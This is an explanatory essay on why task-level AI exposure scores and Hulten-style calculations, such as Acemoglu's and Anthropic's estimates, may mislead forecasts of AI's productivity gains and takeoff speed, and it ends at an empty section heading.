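# Why task-level exposure estimates may mislead forecasts of AI's economic impact and takeoff speed

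## What a task-based forecast is and what it assumes

A task-based forecast estimates AI's economic impact from the tasks people do at work. The forecaster takes a list of tasks, marks the ones that AI could do or greatly speed up, estimates the saving on each, and adds up the savings to get a figure for the whole economy. Banks, consultancies, academic economists and AI companies have made such forecasts, and their results differ widely. Two of the best known, both from 2024, use the same formula, but Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate is roughly ten times Daron Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two and traces the gap to their inputs. Forecasters who use the method also accept its built-in assumptions, whatever inputs they choose.

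### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a unit of work within an occupation, such as drafting a contract clause. Labour economists began to study technology at this level because computers took over only some of what a bookkeeper or a secretary did, which made whole occupations too coarse a unit. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) described work as a series of tasks and argued that computers could perform the "routine" ones, which a machine can carry out by following explicit rules. They expected computers to make workers more valuable in tasks such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading people.

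They tested this on US job descriptions and census data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on analysis and dealing with people, and the shift was largest in the industries that computerized fastest. They estimate that these changes explain 60 percent of the rise in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name.

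That last result is awkward for forecasts based on a fixed list of tasks, because the tasks were changing throughout. Autor and colleagues note in a footnote that firms were also changing how they organized production, which reinforced the shifts in tasks. Their model leaves this out and covers only changes within given jobs.

For the United States, the list usually comes from O\*NET, a public database sponsored by the Department of Labor. It holds more than 19,000 task statements and detailed data on 923 occupations. Its staff revise it every quarter. According to O\*NET's *What's New?*, the August 2026 release added data on emerging tasks for 49 occupations. The database therefore follows changes in work, but it adds new tasks only after workers have begun to do them.

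### From a list of tasks to a growth figure

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a forecast that is a useful example because it shows every step. Anthropic scored the tasks, estimated the saving on each, added up the savings, chose a timetable, and drew a conclusion about growth.

Scoring a task usually means judging whether it is exposed, which means that AI could do it, or substantially speed it up, with the work otherwise organized as it is now. A common threshold is halving the time at equal quality. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) distinguishes exposure from displacement, actual adoption and wage forecasts. Instead of judging exposure, Anthropic's researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude, matched them to O\*NET tasks, and assigned zero time savings to every task that did not appear. Both methods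 assume that today's tasks are the ones that will matter.

The time saved on each task comes from Claude's own estimates of how long the task would take a professional without AI, about 90 minutes on average, and how long it took with AI. The reduction was about 80 percent. The estimates leave out the time people spend checking and fixing the result after they leave the chat, because the transcript ends there. Anthropic notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and sometimes a loss of time.

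Even an accurate estimate of the savings on one task may not hold for the whole organization. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which people review AI output and miss some errors. Those errors later create rework, often for someone else, so a forecast that multiplies exposure by average savings overstates the organization's gains.

To combine the task-level estimates, Anthropic's researchers weighted each task by its share of an occupation's working time and by the occupation's share of all US wages. Hulten's theorem justifies this step. It lets economists multiply a small gain in one activity by that activity's share of the economy to estimate the gain to the whole economy. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) gives the simplest case, in which AI makes half of all tasks 20 percent more productive and the economy gains 10 percent.

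The sum treats tasks as separable, so saving a minute on one is useful regardless of what happens to the others. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that averaging scores across an occupation may wrongly imply this linear structure. Two occupations with the same average score can be affected quite differently if the exposed tasks in one of them belong to a chain of dependent steps. The National Academies give the extreme example of a plant with 1,000 sequential steps, where speeding up 999 of them adds nothing to output if the remaining step is still a bottleneck.

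The forecaster then has to assume how long adoption will take, because the scores don't measure it. Anthropic's researchers assumed that AI would reach universal adoption in ten years and that the models would not improve during that time. Spread over ten years, the total gain would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. If they had assumed twenty years, the same scores would have given about 0.9.

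US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown by about 1.8 percent a year since 2019, so the extra growth would double the rate. Anthropic also converts the figure into total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labour and capital, and gets about 1.1 points a year. TFP growth is the growth in output that added hours and machines do not explain, so it includes gains from better ways of organizing work and from better equipment but does not separate the two. Anthropic calls the exercise an exploration of current usage and warns against reading it as a prediction.

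### Speeding up a task and redesigning the work

The most far-reaching of these assumptions is that the list of tasks, and the way they fit together, will stay the same. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts it first among five limitations that it finds in every exposure measure. Firms often adopt an important technology to change the work process, and the change can make a task irrelevant without a machine performing it. A forecaster can then learn nothing about the worker who used to do the task from its exposure score, whether high or low.

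A machine can speed up a task or make it unnecessary. If a bank gives its tellers a machine that counts notes, customers still queue and the teller still checks the signature on the slip, but the transaction takes a little less time. Cash machines, as Autor and colleagues remark, took over many of the teller's functions although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation. A card and a secret code replaced the signature check, and customers could withdraw cash at midnight. Someone scoring the teller's tasks by what a machine could do would have been right that it couldn't check signatures, but wrong to conclude that this part of the teller's job was safe.

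This second kind of change is reorganization, which means changing which tasks exist, their order, who does them and how a firm manages them. The bank must buy the machines, connect them to its account records, issue the cards, arrange cash refills and find other work for the tellers. Economists call this spending complementary investment, because the technology yields little without it. The National Academies give the simpler example of faster fibre-optic cables, which add no bandwidth until someone pairs them with suitable routers.

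Reorganization matters most for a general-purpose technology, which spreads across most industries, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by the people who use it. The steam engine and electricity are the usual examples. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to have all three characteristics, and that its effect on aggregate productivity still looks small. Anthropic's researchers write that the transformative gains from electrification, computing and the internet came from reorganizing production, and they acknowledge that their own framework cannot predict which reorganizations AI will bring or how quickly.

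Some newer models loosen the assumption. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set how many new tasks for workers appear for each task that AI automates. It also treats tasks as complements, so slow ones hold back the rest. Both features improve on simple adding up. But the user chooses the number of new tasks and the speed at which AI spreads, so the model can trace the consequences of a reorganization without giving any reason to expect a particular one.

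### How large the gain is, and when it arrives

A growth forecast covers both the size of the final gain and when it arrives. This is easy to overlook because the headline figure is usually an annual rate, which divides the gain by the time it takes. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend starting with levels, by asking how much richer the economy will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, while one that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6 percent a year.

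Exposure scores can mislead forecasts of both the size and the speed of AI's economic impact, and the two errors tend to run in opposite directions. The forecast of size is likely to be too low, because it counts the gains from doing existing tasks faster, such as counting banknotes, but leaves out inventions like the cash machine, other new products and new kinds of work. The National Academies add that bottlenecks attract effort because removing them is so valuable, so a technology's long-run effect tends to exceed its short-run effect.

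A task-based forecast is likely to place AI's economic impact too early. An exposure score measures what is technically feasible, but firms then need time to make the complementary investments. They often do not know at first which combination of software, staff and procedures works best, and have to find out by trial.

Neither tendency is certain to hold. Rework and bottlenecks can make the estimate of the final gain too high, and gains could also arrive sooner than forecast. The National Academies observe that much of what businesses need for AI, such as data, computing power and cloud services, is already in place, and that for many users generative AI is just another app. AI systems also keep improving, whereas Anthropic's calculation held them at their 2025 level. Anthropic suggests that its figure could be an approximate lower bound as models progress, but that uneven adoption might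 reduce the gains in the short term.

The two errors are troublesome because they can hide each other. Suppose a forecaster predicts a gain of 10 percent over ten years, and the actual gain is 30 percent over thirty years. The average annual rates are nearly the same, at 0.96 and 0.88 percent. But if most of the actual gain comes late, after firms have reorganized, the first decade might bring only 2 percent. The forecast would then look far too optimistic after ten years and far too pessimistic after thirty.

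### Takeoff speed

The distinction matters most when a forecaster moves from predicting growth to making claims about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from having modest effects to transforming research or the whole economy. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally vague, so people who want to test such claims have looked for something to measure.

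One common measure of takeoff speed is economic growth. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. With Anthropic's forecast added to the recent trend, US output per hour would double in about twenty years. In Korinek and colleagues' "extreme" scenario, US GDP grows by 15 percent in 2030, and at that pace it would double in about five years.

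The other measure is progress in AI research, meaning how fast AI systems improve and how much this speeds up as AI does a growing share of the work of building them. This progress can accelerate without a matching rise in GDP growth. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider GDP growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research adds well under one percent to labour productivity by 2030, because physical tasks hold research back. They call this a likely lower bound, since the model leaves out some of the ways in which research and automation speed each other up.

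A forecaster can also apply the task method to AI research by listing what researchers do, scoring each task and adding up the time saved. This again assumes that the tasks stay fixed, meaning that researchers keep choosing, running and checking experiments as they do now, only faster.

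## Scoring tasks for exposure

Nobody can directly observe whether a task is exposed to AI, so forecasters have to rely on someone's judgement. Researchers have asked experts and online crowds, compared job descriptions with patents, applied written rubrics, and counted what people use AI for. Two defensible methods can give the same worker very different scores, so forecasts based on them will differ even before anyone estimates the savings from AI.

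### Expert ratings and patents

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans produced one of the best-known early exposure scores without rating any tasks. They started with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and its assessments of AI's progress in areas such as image recognition and language modelling. They paid online workers to judge how closely each area relates to human abilities such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. They then used O\*NET's data on how important each ability is in each occupation to combine these ratings into a score for the occupation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that the online workers' general impressions may miss much of what a job requires.

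Michael Webb used patents to measure exposure. He searched for AI patents with keywords such as "neural network", extracted verb-noun pairs like "diagnose, disease" from their titles, and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. Tasks with more overlap received higher exposure scores. This method relies on inventions rather than opinion, and a reader can trace why a task scored high. But two words carry little context, and a keyword search can miss relevant patents or pick up irrelevant ones.

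The two methods rank different occupations as most exposed. Webb's gives the maximum score to astronomers, physicists and water treatment plant operators, among others, while Felten, Raj and Seamans rank genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries highest.

### The Eloundou rubric

Most recent work builds on *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). They wrote a rubric for exposure and had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, apply it to O\*NET's tasks.

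The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the tools mentioned in the task, and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The imagined model handles only text, takes in about 2,000 words, and lacks facts from the past year unless the worker supplies them. The rater then chooses one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model cannot cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality. Tasks that need a high degree of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
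- E1, direct exposure: the model alone can halve the time. Examples are writing or transforming text and code, editing, automating manual work with code, translating, summarizing a medium-length document, giving feedback on it, answering questions about it, and thinking up questions to ask about it.
- E2, exposure through extra software: the model alone may not halve the time, but the rater can easily imagine software built on it that would. Such software might summarize longer documents, fetch current facts or search an organization's own records.
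- E3, exposure with images: the worker would save significant time with the model plus a system that can view, caption and create still images, for example to read text from PDFs.

Equal quality means that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

Eloundou and colleagues merge E3 into E2 for their analysis and calculate three scores for each occupation, using the shares of its tasks with each label:

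- α = E1
- β = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- ζ = E1 + E2

"GPTs are GPTs" treats α as a lower bound and ζ as an upper bound, and mostly reports β. The weight of one half in β is meant to allow for the further investment that the extra software requires. This weight is the only part of the score that accounts for complementary investment, and it is the same for every task and firm.

Suppose a clerk who handles claims at a travel insurer has five tasks:

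| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write letters explaining decisions on claims | E1 | The model writes text from instructions |
| Translate police reports and doctors' notes | E1 | The model translates text |
| Check the customer's policy and earlier claims | E2 | Needs software that searches the insurer's records |
| Enter the amounts from photographed receipts | E3 | Needs a system that reads images |
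| Inspect damaged suitcases at the front desk | E0 | Needs hands and physical presence |

If all five tasks count equally, α is 0.4, β is 0.6 and ζ is 0.8. But the clerk may not spend equal time on them. If letters take 10 percent of the day, translation 5, records 25, receipts 40 and suitcases 20, α falls to 0.15 and β to 0.475, so the job no longer counts as an occupation with β above one half. Eloundou and colleagues adjust for this roughly by giving tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. Mouchel and colleagues use estimates of working time based on O\*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task.

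The 50 percent threshold also discards information. If AI saves the clerk 45 percent of the time spent on letters, the task scores zero, and savings of 50 and 95 percent score the same. Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of what raters imagined. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapts the rubric to allow partial exposure and uses workers' own accounts of their tasks, so two people with the same job title can get different scores.

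### How much the extra software counts

Eloundou and colleagues' most quoted result is that about 80 percent of US workers are in occupations with at least 10 percent of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use β and depend heavily on software that someone would still have to build. With the model alone, workers could do about 15 percent of all tasks in half the time. Adding the software raises the share to 47 percent according to the human raters and 56 percent according to GPT-4.

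Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the 2023 scores with different weights for the tasks that need extra software or images. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 is 5.5 million with a weight of 0, 36.2 million with the usual weight of 0.5, and 74.1 million with a weight of 1. They argue that the right weight can't be determined from data, because it depends on how much today's scores should count software that may come later.

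They also scored the tasks again with seven newer models, gave them news articles and research as evidence, and asked each model to identify the most time-consuming part of the task. These models put only 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the software and image classes, compared with 41 percent in the 2023 scores. After they further adjusted the scores toward observed use of Claude, the score for general pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. The change is large for a paralegal deciding whether to retrain, but it combines the effects of a new rubric, new models and new evidence.

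### Changing the rater

Scores also depend on who applies the rubric. In the original study, GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on direct exposure for 81 percent of tasks. Each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who each picked 15 percent at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between GPT-4's labels and the human raters' was 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for β.

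In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), Yin, Vu and Persico had three newer models score the same tasks with the same rubric. The models' mean exposure scores differed 3.6-fold, and their agreement was as low as 57 percent. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the estimated share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14 to 51 percent across four models, including the original GPT-4. The share of occupations rated high-risk was 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another.

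If a forecaster multiplies the exposed share of tasks by an average saving, the predicted gain will have the same 3.6-fold spread. Yin and colleagues also ran the same employment analysis with each model's scores, and the estimated effects on individual workers differed 2.4-fold. At the county level, one set of scores gave a statistically significant fall in employment, while another gave a rise too small to distinguish from zero.

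Some of the spread might reflect progress in AI. The low figure of 14 percent is also GPT-4's average rating for direct exposure in 2023, and newer models' ratings may have accounted for abilities that GPT-4 lacked. But progress cannot explain why models of about the same age gave different ratings. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses the technology under study to do the measuring. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that a model's ratings mostly reflect the prevailing stories about AI in its training text.

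*AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the research group Cohere Labs (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), notes that ratings are fairly stable for purely physical and purely linguistic work. Models disagree most about supervisors and occupations that mix thinking with physical tasks. Much of what a supervisor does is hard to write down as a separate task, so a rater who sees only the task list has to guess at the rest.

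### Scores based on observed use

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by looking at what people do with AI. Anthropic's (2026) measure, "observed exposure", covers tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and that people also bring to Claude. Theoretical and observed exposure can differ widely. Eloundou and colleagues score authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a model could speed up the task, but it had not seen Claude perform it. Legal constraints, software requirements and the need for a human check can all delay use.

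However, observed exposure depends partly on the older scores. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task counts only if it has at least 100 recorded uses and a 2023 score of at least 0.5. A task that the 2023 raters labeled E0 gets zero, no matter how often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) therefore rejects this kind of hybrid score as independent evidence of adoption.

An AI company's users are also an unrepresentative sample of the workforce. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of US employment but 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of enterprise use. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 percent of employment but 0.7 percent of conversations.

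Yin and Ogut tested whether the choice of exposure score matters by running one employment analysis on 13.1 million survey records and changing only the score. With all ten scores based on Claude or Microsoft Copilot, higher exposure went with lower employment after 2022, but the largest effect was 1.9 times the smallest. They then kept the Eloundou ratings fixed and compared Claude's consumer conversations with its enterprise traffic. In every release they could compare, the consumer data gave a statistically significant negative effect, while the enterprise data gave a positive effect that was not statistically significant. The enterprise data therefore do not show that AI raised employment, but a researcher who had only those data would have missed the negative effect.

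When Yin and Ogut reweighted the scores to match the actual workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 42 percent for the Copilot-based score and by 93 percent for the Anthropic-based score, which left the latter indistinguishable from zero. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The correction is limited because it adjusts for which occupations use Claude but not for which tasks workers in those occupations use it for.

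### The record of earlier scores

Economists were scoring jobs for vulnerability well before language models existed. In the late 2000s, Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of US jobs were offshorable, meaning that someone in another country could do them. Employers did not move jobs abroad on that scale. Blinder had counted the jobs they could move, and they had many reasons to keep such jobs in the US.

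In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. They asked AI experts to label a selection of occupations as automatable or not over the next couple of decades, then trained a program to extend those labels to the rest using O\*NET data. Data entry keyers, tax preparers, insurance underwriters and telemarketers all scored 0.99. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, writing in 2025, find that the widespread job losses people feared from the AI of the 2010s had not happened. Frey and Osborne's forecast period still has some years left, so this is stronger evidence against the speed that many readers inferred than against the estimate itself.

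Frey and Osborne's list of safe work has held up less well. They treated creative and social intelligence as bottlenecks to automation, and generative AI has since made rapid progress in writing and image-making. Their scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, compared with +0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores and +0.54 for those of Felten, Raj and Seamans. Within about a decade, the typical worker rated as exposed went from badly paid to well paid, mostly because researchers had a different technology in mind. A forecaster in 2013 who used the scores to predict where savings would come from would have picked the wrong jobs.

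These scores are hard to prove wrong. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that researchers don't agree on what the scores mean: a high score might mean that the job will disappear, that it will change, or that the worker will need retraining. The scores also leave out wages, prices and the cost of adoption, so even a correct judgement that AI can do a task doesn't show whether a firm would gain by using it.

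### What the scores can do

The scores are still useful, because they clearly capture something about which tasks AI can do. The 2023 scores mark only about 55 percent of all tasks as feasible, yet Anthropic found that those tasks made up 97 percent of the ones people brought to Claude.

The 2023 scores were much less successful at predicting which feasible tasks people would use AI for. Among tasks marked feasible, Mouchel and colleagues compared those with recorded AI use to those without. When one task is drawn at random from each group, the one with recorded use has the higher score about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

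In some comparisons, rankings of occupations are more stable than the totals. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index has a rank correlation of 0.91 with the 2023 scores, even though it puts 6 million fewer workers above the halfway mark. The correlation drops to 0.54 if only direct exposure counts. Northwestern University reports that the rankings from the models in Yin and colleagues' test barely correlate with each other. Mouchel and colleagues' index averages over seven models, which probably explains part of the difference, since averaging smooths out each model's quirks. Even a good ranking is of limited use to a forecaster, because a growth estimate needs the level of exposure.

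Researchers can also update the scores, as Mouchel and colleagues do by releasing dated versions and rating a task again when the evidence on it changes. The Remote Labor Index, one of the newer measures that Lund and colleagues describe, is based on tests rather than opinion. Its makers give AI agents real remote-work projects and count how many the agents complete acceptably. Yin argues in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that exposure scores are still useful indicators of where AI is advancing if researchers publish a range. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, in *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, defends the scores as a stopgap until better data are available, but calls them conjecture rather than measurement.

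Eloundou and colleagues were open about most of these problems. They did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and they admitted that their raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations. They also wrote that if a list of tasks is not a valid picture of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund and colleagues mainly object that other researchers and policymakers then reused the numbers without the warnings. Acemoglu's 2024 growth estimate, for example, starts from these scores.

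### What rescoring cannot fix

Better models, more raters and workforce weights can improve the judgement about a given task, but they don't help if the task disappears for some other reason, as the bank teller's signature check did when cash machines arrived. Suppose the travel insurer starts selling policies that pay a fixed sum as soon as the airline reports a delayed flight or a damaged bag. Customers no longer send receipts or police reports, and few need a letter explaining the decision. The clerk's one E0 task, inspecting suitcases, also disappears, even though no machine has learned to do it.

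A forecaster with perfect knowledge of AI's abilities would still have counted the minutes saved on letters and translation but missed the savings from no longer needing them. The forecaster would also have missed any new customers who bought the policy because it pays without a dispute. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, to include either effect in a score, the people scoring tasks would have to predict how AI changes a whole work process in a particular setting.

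Eloundou and colleagues found that their human raters and GPT-4 tended to have difficulty labelling tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where a model might help but several people would have to change their habits first. In a worked example in their rubric, they label negotiating a contract E2, reasoning that each side could write down its position and let a model settle the differences, though many people would have to accept the new tools. An E2 task receives half weight whether using the model requires all those people to change how they negotiate or just a program that searches a company's files.

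## Turning exposure scores into a growth figure

After scoring tasks for exposure, a forecaster still has to convert the scores into a growth rate. Economists using the usual one-line calculation have estimated AI's contribution to annual TFP growth at anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 1 percentage point.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten worked out how much an improvement in one part of an economy adds to the productivity of the whole. For small improvements, his theorem gives

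growth in TFP ≈ Σ (sales of activity *i* ÷ GDP) × (productivity growth in activity *i*)

where Σ means adding up over all activities. An activity can be an industry or a single task. For a task, forecasters use what firms spend on it in place of sales.

Suppose firms spend $2 of every $100 of GDP on translation, and a new tool cuts the cost of translating by 10 percent. The same translations now require 20 cents less labor and equipment, and the freed labor and equipment can produce something else worth about 20 cents. Output rises by 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. A forecaster can calculate this with little more than a table of wages, without knowing who buys the translations or where the translators go next.

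The 20-cent figure is right only if prices are close to costs, so that people earn roughly what they could produce elsewhere. If some firms charge far more than their costs, an extra worker adds more value there than in a competitive firm. Output then also depends on whether AI moves people into or out of those firms, an effect Hulten's formula doesn't include.

The formula is also accurate only for small improvements. If translation becomes almost free, it may no longer take 2 percent of spending, and the 2 percent weight will be wrong for the later part of the improvement. Finally, the formula allows for firms switching between techniques they already know, but not for techniques or products that nobody has invented yet.

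### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known application of the theorem to AI is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. Its main result is a product of three numbers.

The calculation starts with the share of work that AI can affect. Acemoglu takes the Eloundou exposure scores, weights them by wages, and gets about 20 percent.

Most of that work would not be worth automating within ten years. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) gives the example of a paralegal on $40 an hour with a 20-minute drafting task. If AI saves five minutes, the firm gains about $3, but setting up the tool and checking for errors can easily cost that much. Acemoglu assumes that 23 percent of the exposed tasks will be profitable to automate, which leaves 4.6 percent of all work.

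The 23 percent comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, where a firm often has to build and train its own system. Many firms can use a language model for the price of a subscription, so the figure may be too low for today's AI.

The last number is the saving on each task. Acemoglu averages two early experiments. In one, professional writers with a language model finished about 40 percent faster, and in the other, call-centre workers resolved 14 percent more issues an hour. The average, 27 percent, is slightly too high, because resolving 14 percent more issues an hour cuts the time per issue by only 12 percent. Wages are a little over half the cost of these tasks, so saving 27 percent of the labour saves about 14.4 percent of the total cost.

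Multiplying the three gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066. AI would raise TFP by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, by roughly 1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

Acemoglu then lowers the TFP figure to 0.53 percent because both experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and depend little on context. Deciding how to treat a patient's persistent cough is harder, since the right answer depends on the patient and the doctor may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. The adjustment is equivalent to reducing the average cost saving from 14.4 to about 11.5 percent.

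Because the inputs multiply, the result is very sensitive to them:

| Change | Exposed tasks | Share of these automated | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Allowing for hard tasks | 20% | 23% | 11.5% | 0.53% |
| Half of all work exposed | 50% | 23% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| AI saves 80% of the time | 20% | 23% | 43% | 2.0% |
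| Firms automate every exposed task | 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| The last three together | 50% | 100% | 43% | 21% |

Each of the higher inputs has some support. Eloundou and colleagues estimate that about half of all work is exposed once someone builds the extra software. Anthropic estimated the 80 percent time saving and assumed complete adoption by the end of ten years. Together, these inputs raise the estimated gain about thirtyfold. The formula works only for small gains, so it is unreliable for the 21 percent gain in the bottom row.

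### Why Anthropic's figure is sixteen times as high

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) bases its forecast on the same theorem. Its headline figure of 1.8 percentage points a year is for labour productivity, while Acemoglu's 0.066 is for TFP, so the two are not directly comparable. Anthropic's TFP figure is 1.1 points a year, more than sixteen times Acemoglu's.

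Adhikari attributes the gap almost entirely to how much AI speeds up each task, and puts the share of wages covered at 18 to 20 percent in both calculations. But that share and Adhikari's speedups of 9 to 12 times do not reproduce Anthropic's result. A tenfold speedup on 19 percent of wages would add 4.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, more than twice the headline figure.

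It is possible to work backwards instead. Anthropic's average saving of 80 percent means that tasks go five times as fast. Its researchers enter the natural logarithm of the speedup into the formula, and the logarithm of 5 is about 1.6. To get a total of 0.18 over ten years, the tasks covered must make up about 11 percent of wages, since 0.11 × 1.6 ≈ 0.18. The gap then breaks down roughly as follows:

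| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can help with | 20% | 11% | 0.55 |
| Share of that work done with AI after ten years | 23% | 100% | 4.3 |
| Time saved | 27% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Value entered for that saving | 0.27 | 1.6, not 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53% | 60% | 1.1 |

The ratios multiply to about 16. The largest comes from adoption, where Acemoglu tries to forecast what firms will find profitable within a decade, while Anthropic's researchers calculate what would happen if everyone used AI for these tasks.

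Adhikari explains Anthropic's choice by saying that people who already use Claude for a task have decided that using it is worthwhile. That is a good reason to count their conversations, but a weaker one to assume the same saving every time anyone in the economy does the task. For example, a teacher may ask Claude to plan an unfamiliar lesson and then teach the next ten from old notes.

The difference in time saved partly reflects a real disagreement about the evidence. The experiments Acemoglu used tested models from 2022 and 2023, and better models should save more time. But researchers choose the tasks in an experiment, while the people in Anthropic's data chose which tasks to bring to Claude, and they probably brought ones where they expected it to help.

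Anthropic's estimates also depend on Claude's guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI. Anthropic tested Claude's ability to make such guesses on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the time they spent. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only each task's title and description.

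That rank correlation is respectable, but it shows only whether Claude puts the tasks in roughly the right order. A growth figure also depends on the number of minutes, which Claude tended to overestimate. If Claude estimates 90 minutes for a task that actually takes 60 minutes without AI and 18 with it, correcting the estimate lowers the time saving from 80 to 70 percent and reduces the value entered in the formula by a quarter.

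The total also depends heavily on software developers, who account for 19 percent of the estimated gain. General and operations managers come next with about 6 percent. Anthropic notes that a randomized trial in which developers built complete software features found no time savings from AI.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) later allowed for failures by multiplying the time saved on each task by Claude's success rate on it. This lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations in the Claude app and 1.0 for businesses' automated use. In TFP terms, these estimates are still roughly ten times Acemoglu's. The adjustment may be too small, because it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when the person has lost the time spent on it.

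The cutoff for excluding rare tasks matters even more. Appel and colleagues count only tasks that appear at least 200 times in their sample of a million conversations. According to Adhikari, including the rarer tasks would raise the estimate to about 5 points a year. Speedup estimates for rare tasks are noisy, which is a good reason to leave them out, but there is no economic reason to set the cutoff at 200.

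### When the gains are large

The choice between 0.8 and 1.6 in the table follows from the condition that changes must be small. For a saving of 27 percent, the choice hardly matters, since the logarithm of the speedup is 0.31 instead of 0.27. For a saving of 80 percent, using the logarithm doubles the estimated gain from 0.8 to 1.6.

The travel insurer's clerk spends 10 percent of the day writing letters. If each letter takes a fifth of the time and the number of letters stays the same, the clerk saves 8 percent of the day. With the logarithm, the estimated gain is 0.10 × 1.6, or 16 percent. That estimate is right only if the clerk still spends 10 percent of the day on letters, writing five times as many, and the extra letters are worth having. The number of claims limits how many letters the insurer needs.

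The problem gets worse as the speedup grows. A thousandfold speedup on the letters would give 0.10 × 6.9 = 0.69, which implies the clerk's output doubles. But the clerk can save at most the 10 percent of the day that the letters used to take.

David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general case in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). For larger changes, the effect on output depends on how an activity's share of spending changes with its productivity. If people buy little more of something when it gets cheaper, its share shrinks, each further improvement adds less to output, and Hulten's formula overstates the gain. If they readily switch to it from other things, its share grows and the formula understates the gain.

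The same reasoning works in reverse for losses. Oil was a small part of world spending in the 1970s, but users could not quickly replace it. Baqaee and Farhi found that allowing for this almost triples the estimated effect of the decade's oil shocks on world output.

For AI, the direction of the error depends on the task. Customers might want far more software if it cost a fifth as much, but probably not far more tax returns. A forecaster who uses the logarithm for every task assumes spending on each stays the same, a middle case that few tasks will match.

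### Other estimates

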